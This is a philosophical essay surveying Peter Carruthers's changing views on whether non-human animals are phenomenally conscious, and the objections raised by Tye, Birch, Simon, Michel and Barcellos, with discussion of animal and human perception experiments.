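# Peter Carruthers and his critics on animal consciousness and indeterminacy

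## Carruthers's two views of animal consciousness and the theories behind them

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has defended two unpopular views about the minds of animals. From 1989 to about 2005 he argued that most animals have no conscious experience. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he argued instead that there is no fact of the matter about whether an animal is conscious, so neither "this animal is conscious" nor its denial is true. Both views have critics. The philosopher Michael Tye, in *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), holds that the behaviour of many animals is good evidence that they are conscious. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, denies in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020) that the newer view follows from the theory of consciousness Carruthers bases it on. More recently, *Why We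 Must Care About Animal Consciousness* (2025) charges Carruthers with "nihilism".

Everyone in this dispute agrees that animals are conscious in some sense. An animal is conscious when it is awake rather than asleep or in a coma. It is conscious of a thing when it perceives that thing, as when a mouse perceives a cat outside its hole and stays in. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which belongs to mental states rather than to whole creatures. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when seeing red or having a toothache.

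Even a person can be conscious in one of these senses and not in another. Carruthers points out in *Consciousness Problems*, the first of five posts he wrote for The Brains Blog in January 2020, that a dreamer has experiences without being awake, while a sleepwalker can respond to her surroundings without experiencing them. So the fact that a salmon is awake and sees a fly doesn't show that there is something it is like for the salmon to see it. He thinks people who write about animals make this mistaken inference all the time.

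### A monkey sees a red fruit

Suppose a monkey spots a red fruit among green leaves, takes it to be ripe and picks it. The monkey must have a perceptual state that represents the red. That state has nonconceptual content, meaning that it represents the shade more precisely than any concept the monkey (or a human) has. Is the state conscious?

On a first-order theory, like those Tye and Fred Dretske developed in the 1990s, the monkey's visual state is conscious if it has this sort of content and is available to the monkey's thought and action. It is available, since it leads the monkey to judge the fruit ripe and reach for it. The monkey does not need to have any thought about its seeing. On this account, consciousness will be common among animals, perhaps even among insects.

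A higher-order theory also requires the monkey to have, or be readily able to have, a thought or perception about its own seeing. Besides representing a red fruit, the monkey must be able to represent that it is seeing red, or that something looks red to it. A monkey could be excellent at finding fruit without having this ability.

Higher-order theorists disagree about whether a thought about an experience must actually occur for the experience to be conscious. David Rosenthal holds that it must, though the thought is usually unconscious. Carruthers required only that the experience be available for such a thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) illustrates the appeal of this weaker requirement with the example of looking out over a city from a tower block. You seem to be conscious of the trees, roads, moving cars and colours all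 at once, and it would be extravagant for the brain to produce a separate thought about your experience of each.

### The earlier view

Carruthers began with cases in which people perceive things without feeling anything. In *Brute Experience* (1989) he describes driving a familiar road while thinking about his next holiday. He steers round a double-parked lorry without being aware, then or later, of having seen it. He also cites blindsight, which affects some people with damage to the visual cortex. They insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well about what is there and can often catch a ball thrown from that side. If people can have experiences that feel like nothing, then a dog's sharp eyesight and sensible reactions do not show that its experiences feel like anything.

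In 1989 Carruthers argued that a conscious experience, unlike the driver's, is available to conscious thinking, and that thinking is conscious when it is itself available to be thought about. This is a demanding requirement for an animal, and he concluded that dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs and chickens have only nonconscious experiences.

He soon gave up that account of consciousness but kept the conclusion about animals. *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) starts from the assumption that the mental states of all non-human animals, except possibly the great apes, are nonconscious. By then he based this view on the dispositional higher-order theory of his book *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000), which he later called "dual-content theory" (Carruthers 2005).

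On this theory, when a percept represents red, the brain makes it available to a faculty for thinking about one's own mental states, which can form the belief "I am seeing red". Carruthers also claims that what any state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. Since this faculty can treat the percept as an experience, the percept comes to represent both red and *seeming* red, and the second content is the feel. The percept has this second content because it is available to the faculty, whether or not a thought about it occurs.

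An independent case makes the claim about representation easier to believe. Engineers have built devices for blind people that turn the picture from a video camera into a pattern of touches on the back or tongue. At first the wearers feel only tickling. Once they have controlled the camera themselves for a while, they perceive objects in space. The touches are the same as before, but the rest of the mind now uses them differently.

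One of Carruthers's main arguments for preferring this theory to the simpler first-order theory came from the work of David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who proposed that humans have two visual systems. One guides movement as it happens and has unconscious outputs, while the other supports recognition and planning and has outputs that are, in humans, conscious. Their patient D.F., who had damage to the recognition system, could not tell which way a slot was oriented but could post a letter through it almost normally. Both systems produce fine-grained content. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, Carruthers grants that only the planning system's outputs reach belief and decision, and asks why that should give them a feel. He thought that first-order theorists had no good answer and that the second content, *seeming* red, supplied one.

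The higher-order theory implied that animals aren't conscious only when combined with the empirical premise that they can't think about experiences. Psychologists were still arguing over whether chimpanzees can, and if chimpanzees can't, then probably no other animal can. Carruthers would count chimpanzees or dolphins as conscious if they turned out to have higher-order thoughts. Other higher-order theorists interpret the evidence more generously. Scrub jays, for example, re-hide food that another bird has watched them store, and Rocco Gennaro takes this as a sign that they understand something about other minds.

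Most people find it obvious that a cat's life feels like something to the cat. Carruthers explained why they would think so even if it were false. We work out what a cat perceives by imagining the scene from its point of view, and the perceptions we imagine always feel like something, because we don't know how to imagine unconscious ones. This explanation removes one reason to trust the intuition, but Carruthers needed his theory of consciousness to argue that the intuition is false.

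He also didn't think the cat's behaviour could settle the matter. He compares a monkey choosing a red fruit with a shopper choosing a red tomato. Each sees the red, believes that red things are ripe, and wants something ripe. If the shopper lost the ability to represent *seeming* red, she would still pick the same tomato. If that is right, consciousness explains almost nothing about the behaviour that humans share with monkeys, which weakens a case like Tye's.

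### The change of mind

Carruthers joined his former opponents in 2017, when his paper *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* defended the theories of Bernard Baars, Tye and Daniel Dennett against an attack he had made in 2000 and 2005. Of their theories, he settled on global workspace theory, which Baars had proposed in the 1980s.

*Human and Animal Minds* gives the reasons in full. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who reviewed the book, finds in it four conditions that any theory of phenomenal consciousness has to meet:

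1. Fineness of grain. People consciously tell apart many more shades and sounds than they have concepts for, unless pointing and thinking "that shade" counts as having a concept.
2. Widespread unconscious perception. A theory must leave room for a great deal of it, including some within the visual system that serves recognition and planning.
3. Aptness to raise the "hard problem", which is the puzzle of why anything in the brain should come with a feel. Consciousness must be something we can think about in a way that prompts the thought "my brain could have been just the same, and yet *this* might have been missing".
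4. All-or-nothing character. A human mental state is either conscious or not. Experiences can be faint or blurred, but making out a vague shape in the mist is still definitely like something.

Carruthers argues that most theories of consciousness fail. He says that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system integrates information, meets none of the conditions except fineness of grain. He makes the same objections to a theory that locates consciousness in the brainstem, and he also rejects Ned Block's theory, on which we experience more than we can hold in mind and report. He argues that Rosenthal's theory fails on fineness of grain because it explains consciousness by thoughts, which are made of concepts. That leaves global workspace theory and his own dual content theory, and he chooses global workspace theory because it is simpler.

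According to global workspace theory, a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, reasoning, planning and report. In *The Global Workspace*, another of his Brains Blog posts, Carruthers adds that only the nonconceptual part of what the brain broadcasts contributes to what an experience feels like. He therefore describes phenomenal consciousness as "globally broadcast nonconceptual content".

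Carruthers's favorite evidence comes from experiments in which the stimulus stays the same but awareness of it varies. Experimenters flash a faint image, then a second one that masks it. If the timing is right, people notice the first image on only about half the trials. The brain activity it causes spreads widely when they see it but stays local when they miss it. Carruthers argues that this spread isn't just the brain preparing to answer, because it also appears when people give a response whether or not they saw anything, and when they merely watch. He has since conceded, in the comments under *The Positive Semantic Argument*, that one electrical signal long taken for a mark of consciousness may reflect preparation to respond, though he thinks plenty of other evidence remains.

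The spread also seems to have a threshold. If neural activity reaches it, the activity "ignites" and sends the content everywhere; otherwise, it stays local. This fits the all-or-nothing condition, at least for humans, though Simon notes that even a sharp neural step is gradual on a fine enough timescale. These findings only show which brain events accompany consciousness in humans. Carruthers admits that identifying consciousness with those events takes a further step, which he thinks is safe for anyone with principled reasons to reject non-physical properties of experience.

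Global workspace theory is the simpler of Carruthers's two finalists. Dual content theory already needed the brain to make percepts widely available, and global broadcast was an obvious way to do it. Dual content theory also added a theory of representation and a second layer of content, which are unnecessary if broadcast alone can meet all four conditions. For years Carruthers thought that it couldn't. Simon does not say which condition seemed to be the obstacle, but it was presumably aptness to raise the hard problem, given the old objection that availability to belief and planning could not explain what an experience feels like.

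Carruthers now fills the gap with an account of phenomenal concepts, the first-person concepts, such as "this feel", with which someone picks out their own experience without describing it. He used to treat them as concepts for recognising an experience, and he explains in *Reducing the Phenomenal* why he stopped. When Mary, an imaginary scientist who has never seen colour, first sees red, she thinks, "So *this* is what it is like." She is pointing at her experience, and she can't be recognising it because she has never had it before. Someone who looks at a paint sample and thinks "this is the colour for the living room" is also pointing, but at the colour. Mary's "this" refers to her own perceptual state because she tacitly uses the concept of experience.

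Because such a concept describes nothing, no amount of information about brains and functions will ever entail that a creature has *this*. We can always imagine a zombie, a being physically and functionally just like us that lacks it. On Carruthers's account, the gap is between two ways of thinking about a single state, not in the world. He keeps the higher-order element of his old theory but moves it from the conscious percept to the concept that a person applies to the percept when puzzling over it, and a percept can be conscious without anyone puzzling over it.

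This is also why he denies that there are qualia, meaning intrinsic properties of experience beyond its physical, functional and representational ones. In 1989 he had left room for them. He still accepts that people have experiences. Replying to a commenter on *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he says that if "qualia" means only whatever gives rise to thoughts about zombies, then qualia exist, and they are globally broadcast nonconceptual content. Long before, David Chalmers had objected that Baars's theory never explains why broadcast information should be felt. Carruthers thinks this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that the feeling is something extra. His reply is fair to someone who offers the objection as a refutation, but it won't persuade readers who are already convinced that there is something extra, and they have little reason to accept his view of animals either.

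Carruthers now concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether any non-human animal is phenomenally conscious, although one would expect his new theory to include the animals that his higher-order theory had excluded. When he held the higher-order theory, he said that a first-order theory would make consciousness widespread, and that animals with no higher-order thoughts may well have globally broadcast states. He recalls that he, like Tye, used to take for granted the inference from a first-order theory to widespread consciousness. He had abandoned it by November 2017, when he gave a talk called *The problem of animal consciousness* at New York University.

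## Whether behaviour can show that animals are conscious

Critics attacked Carruthers's higher-order theory mainly for what it implied about animals. If an experience can feel like something only to a creature able to think about it, then a dog with a broken leg probably feels nothing, and critics thought this was a good reason to doubt the theory. Some complained that he had made a typically human ability, reasoning about one's own experience, a condition of having conscious experience. In 2001 he answered several critics, including Colin Allen, José Bermúdez and William Seager, in an online forum on his book. Pérez argued in *Why Should Our Mind-Reading Abilities Be Involved in the Explanation of Phenomenal Consciousness?* that either first-order and higher-order theorists are only disagreeing about words, or the higher-order theorists have misunderstood what they have to explain.

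None of this is positive evidence that animals are conscious. The usual argument is that animals behave as we do when they are hurt and have nerves like ours, so they probably feel pain as we do. Allen (2004), in *Animal Pain*, was dismissive of wholesale denials of animal pain, but he thought this argument was weak because a sceptic can point to a difference for every similarity. The philosopher Gary Varner had drawn up a table of six conditions relevant to pain, such as having natural opioids and nociceptors (nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli), and found that only mammals clearly met all six. But the table listed amphibians and reptiles as lacking nociceptors, when there was already firm evidence that frogs have them. Allen thought that better data would not solve the problem either, because nobody can say how much each condition should count without a theory connecting the conditions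 to conscious pain.

Robert Lurz offered a more direct argument in 2002. We may explain why a shopper picked one tomato over another by mentioning her conscious experience of its colour, and we explain why a hiker froze in front of a grizzly bear by mentioning his conscious sight of it. Animals also choose fruit and freeze in front of predators. Lurz concluded that we have much the same reason to credit animals with conscious experiences as we do other people.

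Carruthers replied in 2005 that this conflates two claims. The shopper's experience is conscious and explains her choice, but it doesn't follow that she chooses as she does *because* it is conscious. He calls this mistake the "in virtue of" illusion. To find out which feature of the experience explains her choice, he looks for the general law that covers the choice. The same law covers the monkey with its red fruit, and it is stated in terms of seeing red, not *seeming* red.

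Common sense seems to make this mistake in at least one case. Most people would say that their conscious sight of a cup guides their fingers to it. If Milner and Goodale are right, the guidance comes from the visual system whose outputs are unconscious. Carruthers still thinks consciousness matters when someone describes an experience, or notices that a thing looks different from how it is. But an animal that can't think about its experiences won't do either.

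Carruthers gives the same kind of answer to some more striking experiments. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied monkeys without the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, a loss that produces blindsight in people. Using the side on which one monkey could see normally, they trained her to press a button if no light followed a warning tone. When they then showed her a light on her blind side, she pressed the button for "no light", although other tests showed that she could detect such lights. This could be taken as evidence that she had lost conscious vision on that side, as human patients do, and therefore that monkeys with intact brains see consciously. Carruthers objects that her response means only "there is no light", not "I am not seeing a light", so she can make that judgment without thinking about her own vision.

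Monkeys and dolphins can also opt out of hard choices. If they have to judge whether a tone is high and can't tell, they often take a third option, such as moving on to the next trial. People do this too, and explain that they knew they were unsure. J. David Smith and colleagues argued in 2003 that the animals probably have a similar awareness. Carruthers thinks that degrees of belief are enough to explain the behaviour. On his account, an animal pulled equally towards two answers becomes anxious, and it follows a rule of thumb to take the third option when in that state. He adds that people's explanations of their own behaviour are poor evidence of its causes. When experimenters showed the word "Walk!" only to the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient, he got up and explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

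These replies defend higher-order theory by showing that it can explain the behaviour, but they don't show that it is true. Carruthers admits in a footnote that he has no theory-independent evidence that the shopper would choose the same tomato without the content *seeming* red. A first-order theorist will say that seeing red in this way is having a conscious experience, so the law covering the monkey and the shopper is about consciousness after all. Carruthers now accepts a first-order theory for humans, so he needed a different answer to Tye.

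### Bees, crabs and Newton's Rule

Tye tries to settle the matter without relying on any theory of consciousness, including his own. In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, he works from two modest-looking principles. On what he calls the Simple View, a mental state is conscious if and only if it is an experience, and a creature is conscious when it is having at least one experience. *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* interprets him as also holding that every perceptual state is conscious.

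His other principle is Newton's Rule, which says that we should attribute similar behaviour to similar causes unless we have a reason to think otherwise. People who prick a hand on a rose thorn pull the hand away and protect it because it hurts. If a dog does much the same with its paw, we may infer that the paw hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* traces a version of the rule to the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who in 1894 based inferences about animal minds on the principle that behaviour like ours has causes like ours.

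Tye calls a reason to withhold the inference a "defeater". A defeater has to be a reason to believe that the animal's behaviour has causes we can't reconcile with the explanation in terms of pain. The mere possibility that the animal is an unfeeling machine is not enough.

The bees and crabs in his title come from two experiments. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, trained honeybees on two smells, made by mixing the same two chemicals in ratios of 1:9 and 9:1. One smell came with sugar and the other with bitter quinine, and the bees learned to extend their mouthparts for the first and hold them back for the second. The experimenters then shook one group hard for 60 seconds, to imitate a predator attacking the hive, and tested the bees on the two smells and three mixtures in between. The shaken bees were more likely to hold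 back from the smell paired with quinine and from the new mixture closest to it. Anxious people similarly tend to expect the worst from something ambiguous.

For *Pain Experience in Hermit Crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs were in a kind of shell the species prefers, and others were in a kind it likes less. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer of them left the preferred kind. Most shocked crabs stayed in. When these crabs were offered a new shell, they were more likely than unshocked crabs to move into it, and they approached it faster and inspected it less first.

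Tye finds no defeater in either case. The crab experiment seems to me the more persuasive of the two, or at least the harder to dismiss as a reflex, since a simple reflex wouldn't depend on the shell's quality or change how a crab looks for a new shell afterwards.

The bee experiment is less persuasive, because it isn't clear that the *feeling* of anxiety makes people pessimistic. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that a "defensive survival circuit", distinct from the mechanisms of conscious experience, controls much of what we call a fear response in humans and other mammals. If anxiety works similarly, Newton's Rule might entitle us to infer only that bees have such a circuit too.

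Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, argues that the rule is only as good as its list of defeaters. People learn to avoid harmful stimuli, but so do a nematode worm with 302 neurons and a rat's spinal cord that experimenters have disconnected from the brain. It would be credulous to infer from this alone that the worm or the spinal cord is in pain, so Tye needs some defeaters. Yet he denies that lacking a cortex is one, citing carers' reports about children born with severe cortical damage. Birch replies that if those reports established consciousness without a cortex, they would also support a theory that locates consciousness lower in the brain, and Tye would gain nothing by staying neutral between theories. Bees are a harder case still, since strictly speaking they have no midbrain. Without a theory, Tye has no principled way to decide which of these differences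 matter.

### The distracted driver

In *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers challenges what Tye's inference assumes about humans. Tye uses Newton's Rule to infer that if a human behaviour has a conscious cause, similar behaviour in an animal has a similar cause. But unconscious perception guides much human behaviour, some of it flexible. If Tye counts all perception as conscious, he will credit animals with consciousness because they do things that people can do unconsciously. If he tries to separate the conscious causes from the unconscious ones, Carruthers says, he will need a theory of consciousness, which he hoped to avoid.

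Tye and Carruthers disagree about Carruthers's example of a daydreaming driver who steers round a lorry without noticing it. Tye thinks the driver consciously experiences the lorry but lacks a higher-order state that would make him aware of the experience. If Tye is right, we can infer that a dog trotting round the same lorry consciously experiences it too. Carruthers denies that the driver's experience is conscious, so on his account the example gives us no reason to think the dog's is.

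Asking the driver can't settle whether he experienced the lorry, because he would say that he didn't notice it whether he had no experience of it or had one that he paid no attention to and forgot at once. Carruthers has better examples. In an experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea (2018), which Birch describes, people were shown arrowheads and then indicated on which side of a screen a target appeared. The arrowheads primed a response in the direction they pointed, even when a second image masked them so that people didn't consciously see them. Tye could insist that people experience the masked arrowheads but can't report them, though it is hard to see how anyone would check. If he instead allows that people perceive the arrowheads without experiencing them, he has to say how we can tell whether a crab experiences what it perceives.

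Carruthers wins this exchange, I think it is fair to say, though he wins less than he needs.

Experimenters can find out which human abilities depend on conscious perception without a complete theory of consciousness. They can use masking to compare what people can do with a stimulus when they report seeing it and when they don't.

### Comparing seen and unseen stimuli

Birch bases his own method on comparisons of this kind. He calls it "theory-light" because it assumes only that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes a cluster of cognitive abilities easier to exercise on it. Supporters of first-order, higher-order and global workspace theories can all accept this assumption, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis, but it rules out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition.

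He suggests three abilities that might belong to the cluster:

- **Trace conditioning.** A tone sounds, and a second later a puff of air hits the eye. People learn to blink at the right moment only if they are aware of how the tone and the puff are related.
- **Rapid reversal learning.** In the arrowhead experiment, people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned which side they predicted, and adjusted within 100 trials when the experimenters reversed the pattern. People who saw only masked arrowheads did not.
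- **Cross-modal learning.** People may find it easier to connect a sight with a sound when they are conscious of both, but the evidence for this is disputed.

Finding these abilities in an animal would not be enough to show that it is conscious, since a sceptic could say that it exercises them all unconsciously. Birch therefore proposes to mask the stimulus for the animal too. If masking removes the whole cluster at once and leaves simpler kinds of learning intact, as it does in people, he thinks the best explanation is that the animal consciously perceives the unmasked stimulus. The animal can't tell us whether the mask worked, but if a mask that disrupts one of the abilities also disrupts the others, that is evidence both that it worked and that the abilities depend on consciousness.

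Bees have some of the abilities Birch is looking for. They master reversals in fewer than 100 trials. Honeybees can connect a smell with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, though there is no evidence that they learn the length of the delay. Bumblebees that had learned to expect a reward from a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns they could see. When Birch wrote, however, there was no evidence on whether masking affects any of these abilities in bees, and he declined to say whether bees are conscious.

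Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) made this sort of comparison with rhesus monkeys in *Disentangling Perceptual Awareness from Nonconscious Processing in Rhesus Monkeys*. A cue appeared on one side of a screen and predicted a target on the opposite side. When people could see the cue, they used it to anticipate the target and responded faster. When the cue was too brief to see, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. Over seven experiments, the researchers established this reversal in people and then found it in monkeys.

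The result improves on the blindsight experiment in that it doesn't depend on treating any response as a report. A sceptic could say that a monkey pressing a "no light" button was just doing something else that unconscious information can guide. In this experiment, visible and invisible cues have opposite effects in people, and the monkeys show the same pattern. But this is only one ability, and Birch asks for a cluster of them.

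The evidence from monkeys also does little damage to the higher-order view. In 2005 Carruthers already expected many animals to have some percepts that reach belief, memory and planning, and some that do not. He could say that a visible cue reaches the monkey's planning while an invisible one only captures its attention, and that neither requires the monkey to think about its own seeing. He would have to add that people use the visible cue in the same way, and that their awareness of seeing it doesn't explain why they can use it. He said the same about the shopper and her tomato. The evidence is a problem only for higher-order theorists who think that people need higher-order thought to use the cue.

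His newer view is even easier to reconcile with the result. A global workspace theorist would expect signals from visible cues to spread more widely through a monkey's brain than signals from invisible ones, and Carruthers can accept that they do. But in a post for The Brains Blog, he says there is no answer to whether the states of monkeys and human infants are phenomenally conscious, because there is no additional property to inquire about. Birch's inference to the best explanation assumes that such a property exists.

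A critic who uses the monkeys against Carruthers therefore has to show that what they share with us is what makes our own states conscious. Birch thinks that further research might establish this by finding a core broadcast mechanism in every animal that has the cluster and showing that it explains why the abilities come and go together. Carruthers could still ask why an animal that has the core but lacks the rest of the human workspace should count as conscious.

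## The argument that there is no fact of the matter, and objections to it

An imaginary animal called the dorrin eats figs. The smell of a ripe fig either stays in the dorrin's olfactory system or crosses a threshold and spreads through its whole brain, reaching the systems that choose actions, store long-term memories and sustain moods. The dorrin can hold back from a fig while a rival is watching. But it can't report anything or think about its own perceptions, and it doesn't rehearse actions in its head. Is there something it is like for a dorrin to smell a fig?

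Carruthers thinks this question has no answer, and his argument begins with the claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Matthias Michel, a philosopher who reviewed *Human and Animal Minds* in 2021, explains the claim by contrasting baldness, which comes in degrees, with being a triangle, which does not. Carruthers thinks consciousness is like being a triangle, even when what we experience is faint or blurred.

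This causes no trouble for global workspace theory in humans, because broadcast in the human brain has a sharp threshold too, but it does in other species. In his 2017 talk, Carruthers listed what varies between species: verbal report, awareness of one's own mental states, executive function, long-term memory and lasting emotional reactions. Executive function is a bundle of abilities, such as inhibiting actions, directing attention and searching memory. An animal can have some of these and lack others, or have a simpler version of one. The dorrin's broadcast is as sharp as ours, but the broadcast and the systems that receive it can together resemble the human arrangement more or less closely.

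A dorrin can have something more or less like a human global workspace, but it can't be more or less conscious. One might conclude from this mismatch that the theory is wrong. Carruthers replies that the mismatch doesn't arise in humans, where he thinks any theory of consciousness has to start, and concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether the dorrin is conscious.

Carruthers can't avoid this by counting all nonconceptual content as conscious, whatever the brain does with it. As he points out on The Brains Blog, masked images and the visual signals that guide our hands have such content, yet both are standard examples of unconscious perception.

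Carruthers holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious, which differs from the more familiar view that we can never know what they feel. Eric Thomson, a commenter on the blog, objected that cats might well be conscious even if we had no way of knowing what their experiences were like. Carruthers answered that his theory's lack of a verdict on cats is a fault only if experience has some intrinsically subjective property that the theory leaves out. He agrees that if there were such properties, or qualia, it would be a factual question which animals had them. But he thinks there are none, so someone who knew everything about how a dorrin's mind works would have nothing left to find out.

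Dylan Black notes in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* that the argument also extends easily to cognitive theories of consciousness other than global workspace theory.

### Degrees and midpoints

Carruthers argues against saying that a dorrin is conscious to the degree that its mind resembles ours. He can't make sense of being slightly conscious, but his talk also gave reasons that don't depend on this. He allowed that the concept of consciousness might be all-or-nothing while the property it picks out comes in degrees. But one species might be closer to us in memory and another in self-control, and there is no single scale of resemblance for scientists to discover. It is also unclear what would count as zero on such a scale.

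Another proposal is to count an animal's state as conscious if it is more like human broadcast than like human unconscious perception, just as we might call a shade red if it is closer to pure red than to pure yellow. But human unconscious perception includes processes as different as the guidance of habits, sleepwalking and the visual control of reaching, and an animal's states might not be much like any of these or much like human broadcast. The rule would then be more like calling a shade red if it is closer to pure red than to pure blue, which would probably make yellow a kind of red. According to Simon, Carruthers argues in the book that this sort of boundary would increase the indeterminacy.

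We could still declare some degree of resemblance sufficient. Carruthers doesn't object to doing so, as long as nobody thinks it amounts to *discovering* that dorrins are conscious.

### The two semantic arguments

Carruthers has two further arguments, which he calls "semantic" because they concern what our concepts apply to. The negative argument considers someone with a toothache who thinks "this feel". She isn't following a public rule about what the concept covers or deferring to experts about it. Her use of the concept doesn't determine how similar to hers a dorrin's mind would have to be for its pain to count as another case of *this*. Carruthers thinks that if there are no qualia, nothing else determines this either.

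Carruthers introduces the positive argument on The Brains Blog with a house-hunting example. Someone visiting a city she is about to move to exclaims, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" No single feature of the place explains her reaction, and she couldn't list all the features that do. He suggests that another neighbourhood across town is also of this sort if someone with exactly her dispositions to judge would say so on seeing it.

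Carruthers then applies the test to a monkey. The monkey has states like *this* if our dispositions to judge, placed in its mind, would lead it to judge that some of its states are like *this*. Seeing a neighbourhood doesn't change it, but giving a monkey these dispositions means giving it the ability to reflect on its own perceptions, and Carruthers says that a monkey with that ability would be quite another creature. So the test can't show whether the monkey as it is has states like *this*. It works for other human adults because they already have the dispositions.

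Simon shows that the test gives strange results for a goldfish. To have our dispositions to judge, the goldfish would need a global workspace and a human ability to think about its own mind. It would then correctly judge that it was conscious, so any goldfish would pass, whatever its actual mind was like. The test also gives no stable answer about any particular state, because a goldfish could be given these abilities in more than one way. Its sight of a food pellet might reach the workspace in one version and not in another.

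If a test changes the thing it tests, that doesn't show that there was no fact beforehand. To see whether a tomato in a closed fridge is red, we have to open the door and let in some light. We are confident that it was already red in the dark because it has a property that opening the door doesn't change. Carruthers would say that consciousness is different, since without qualia there is no such property for "this sort" to refer to. But then he also has to show that nothing else in the monkey, such as a broadcast mechanism like ours, could be the property. His critics have put much of their effort into this point.

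### A double standard?

Birch argues in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* that Carruthers applies a double standard to the ordinary concept of consciousness. Most of us find it hard to imagine being slightly conscious, and find it obvious that either there is something it is like to be a dorrin or there isn't. Carruthers thinks no future science could overturn the intuition against degrees, yet he expects the intuition that there must be an answer to give way. Birch thinks science might persuade us that consciousness comes in degrees, but probably won't persuade us that there are no facts about it outside healthy adult humans.

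Carruthers says in his book that a theory of human consciousness needn't fit our intuitions about animals, since these vary so much from person to person. Michel objects that people who disagree about whether bees are conscious probably all assume that the question has an answer. If he had to give up either that intuition or the intuition that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, he would give up the second. He doesn't think he has to, because he doubts that the evidence for global workspace theory is strong enough to force the choice.

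Carruthers could reply by appealing to his claim on The Brains Blog that intuitions about which other creatures are conscious have no warrant unless we have a successful theory of what our phenomenal concepts pick out. He could add that we learn from our own experience that consciousness is all-or-nothing, whereas our feeling that there must be a fact about the dorrin concerns another creature. The intuitions do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't help him much, because if we can't learn from our own experience what is in a dorrin's mind, we can't learn from it that nothing in there is *partly* conscious.

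Simon suggests limiting the all-or-nothing claim to creatures that are definitely conscious. In such a creature, each state is either definitely conscious or definitely not. This version leaves room for creatures about which nothing is definite, so it fits what Carruthers says about animals. But Simon worries that reflection on our own experience can't support even this narrower claim, because ruling out every kind of indeterminacy is harder than ruling out ordinary vagueness, like that of "bald".

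If Carruthers gave up the all-or-nothing claim, his negative argument would be weaker, because we could then say that the dorrin is conscious to some degree, although he would still ask which resemblances count towards the degree. His positive argument would be unaffected, because it doesn't use the claim. Victor Machado Barcellos, a philosopher at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, points this out in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, even though he is trying to refute both arguments.

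Tye also thinks that consciousness is sharp, but he draws a different conclusion. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), he argues that everything physical has borderline cases except a hypothetical level of reality beneath quantum physics, which has intrinsic properties of its own. He looks there for something sharp enough to be consciousness. Barcellos classes him with the panpsychists, who hold that consciousness, or some ingredient of it, belongs to the basic stuff of the world. Someone who finds both Tye's and Carruthers's conclusions hard to believe has some reason to question their shared assumption that consciousness is sharp.

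Barcellos argues that Carruthers can't consistently treat consciousness as all-or-nothing. If consciousness is nothing but broadcast representational content, and representation comes in degrees, then consciousness comes in degrees too. He borrows an example from Tye in which "meat" once meant anything edible and slowly came to mean flesh, so that at some point it didn't clearly mean either. Carruthers could reply that this example is about concepts, so Barcellos adds a perceptual case, a drawing that people see first as a rat and then as a man's face. He says that the change is gradual. He also argues that if representation evolved, as wings did, some ancestral states must have been borderline cases of representing anything at all.

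The drawing that can be seen as a rat or a man doesn't support Barcellos's argument, because a person halfway between the two is definitely having an experience, even if its content is unsettled. The threshold Carruthers relies on concerns whether the brain broadcasts a content, not how definite the content is. Evolution is a better example, because it may be unsettled whether some creatures' brains had any content to broadcast. But those creatures would be remote ancestors of ours, and Carruthers already says there is no fact of the matter about whether they were conscious.

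### What "this feel" refers to

Both semantic arguments depend on a view about what determines what a phenomenal concept refers to. Birch presents Carruthers with a dilemma here, which Barcellos explains at length. If our intentions fix what "this feel" refers to, then it refers to a quality of experience, because that is what people have in mind when they think "this feel", not information that their brain is sharing among its systems. In that case, Carruthers is wrong to deny that there are such qualities. If our intentions don't fix the reference, then "this feel" might refer to something that nobody has in mind, perhaps something that animals share, and Carruthers can't rule this out by examining our intentions.

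Carruthers can answer the objection about qualities. People may intend to refer to how an experience feels, and how it feels may turn out to be broadcast content, just as people who pointed at lightning were pointing at an electrical discharge without knowing it. But this answer makes the rest of the dilemma worse, because if facts about the brain help to determine what we have been referring to, they might also determine whether dorrins have it.

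Carruthers might say instead that our dispositions to judge fix the reference. Barcellos complains that Carruthers gives both answers on a single page of *Human and Animal Minds* and has no evidence for either. A dualist who enjoys an ice cream and thinks "this is a pleasurable experience" may mean a non-physical property, while a panpsychist may mean a property that underlies all matter. Barcellos also cites research suggesting that the intuitions behind the hard problem aren't very widespread among people who don't study philosophy. He wants Carruthers to base his semantics on surveys of what people actually have in mind, including people in hunter-gatherer communities.

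This is a reasonable request to make of a philosopher who appeals to experiments as often as Carruthers does, but the surveys might not help Barcellos. If people turned out to mean different things by "this feel", there would be more indeterminacy about animals. Barcellos has a better point when he says that the indeterminacy may come from Carruthers's theory of reference and have nothing special to do with animals.

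Simon's objection makes this point more concrete. Suppose that phenomenal concepts refer to a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not we have a word for it. Simon reports that Carruthers considers two candidates. One is the role of giving the mind a centre, so that its various systems coordinate around the same representations. The other is narrower and covers only the attention-like networks that play this role. Neither is perfectly precise, but Simon points out that either would make many animals definitely conscious. The dorrin would presumably be one of them.

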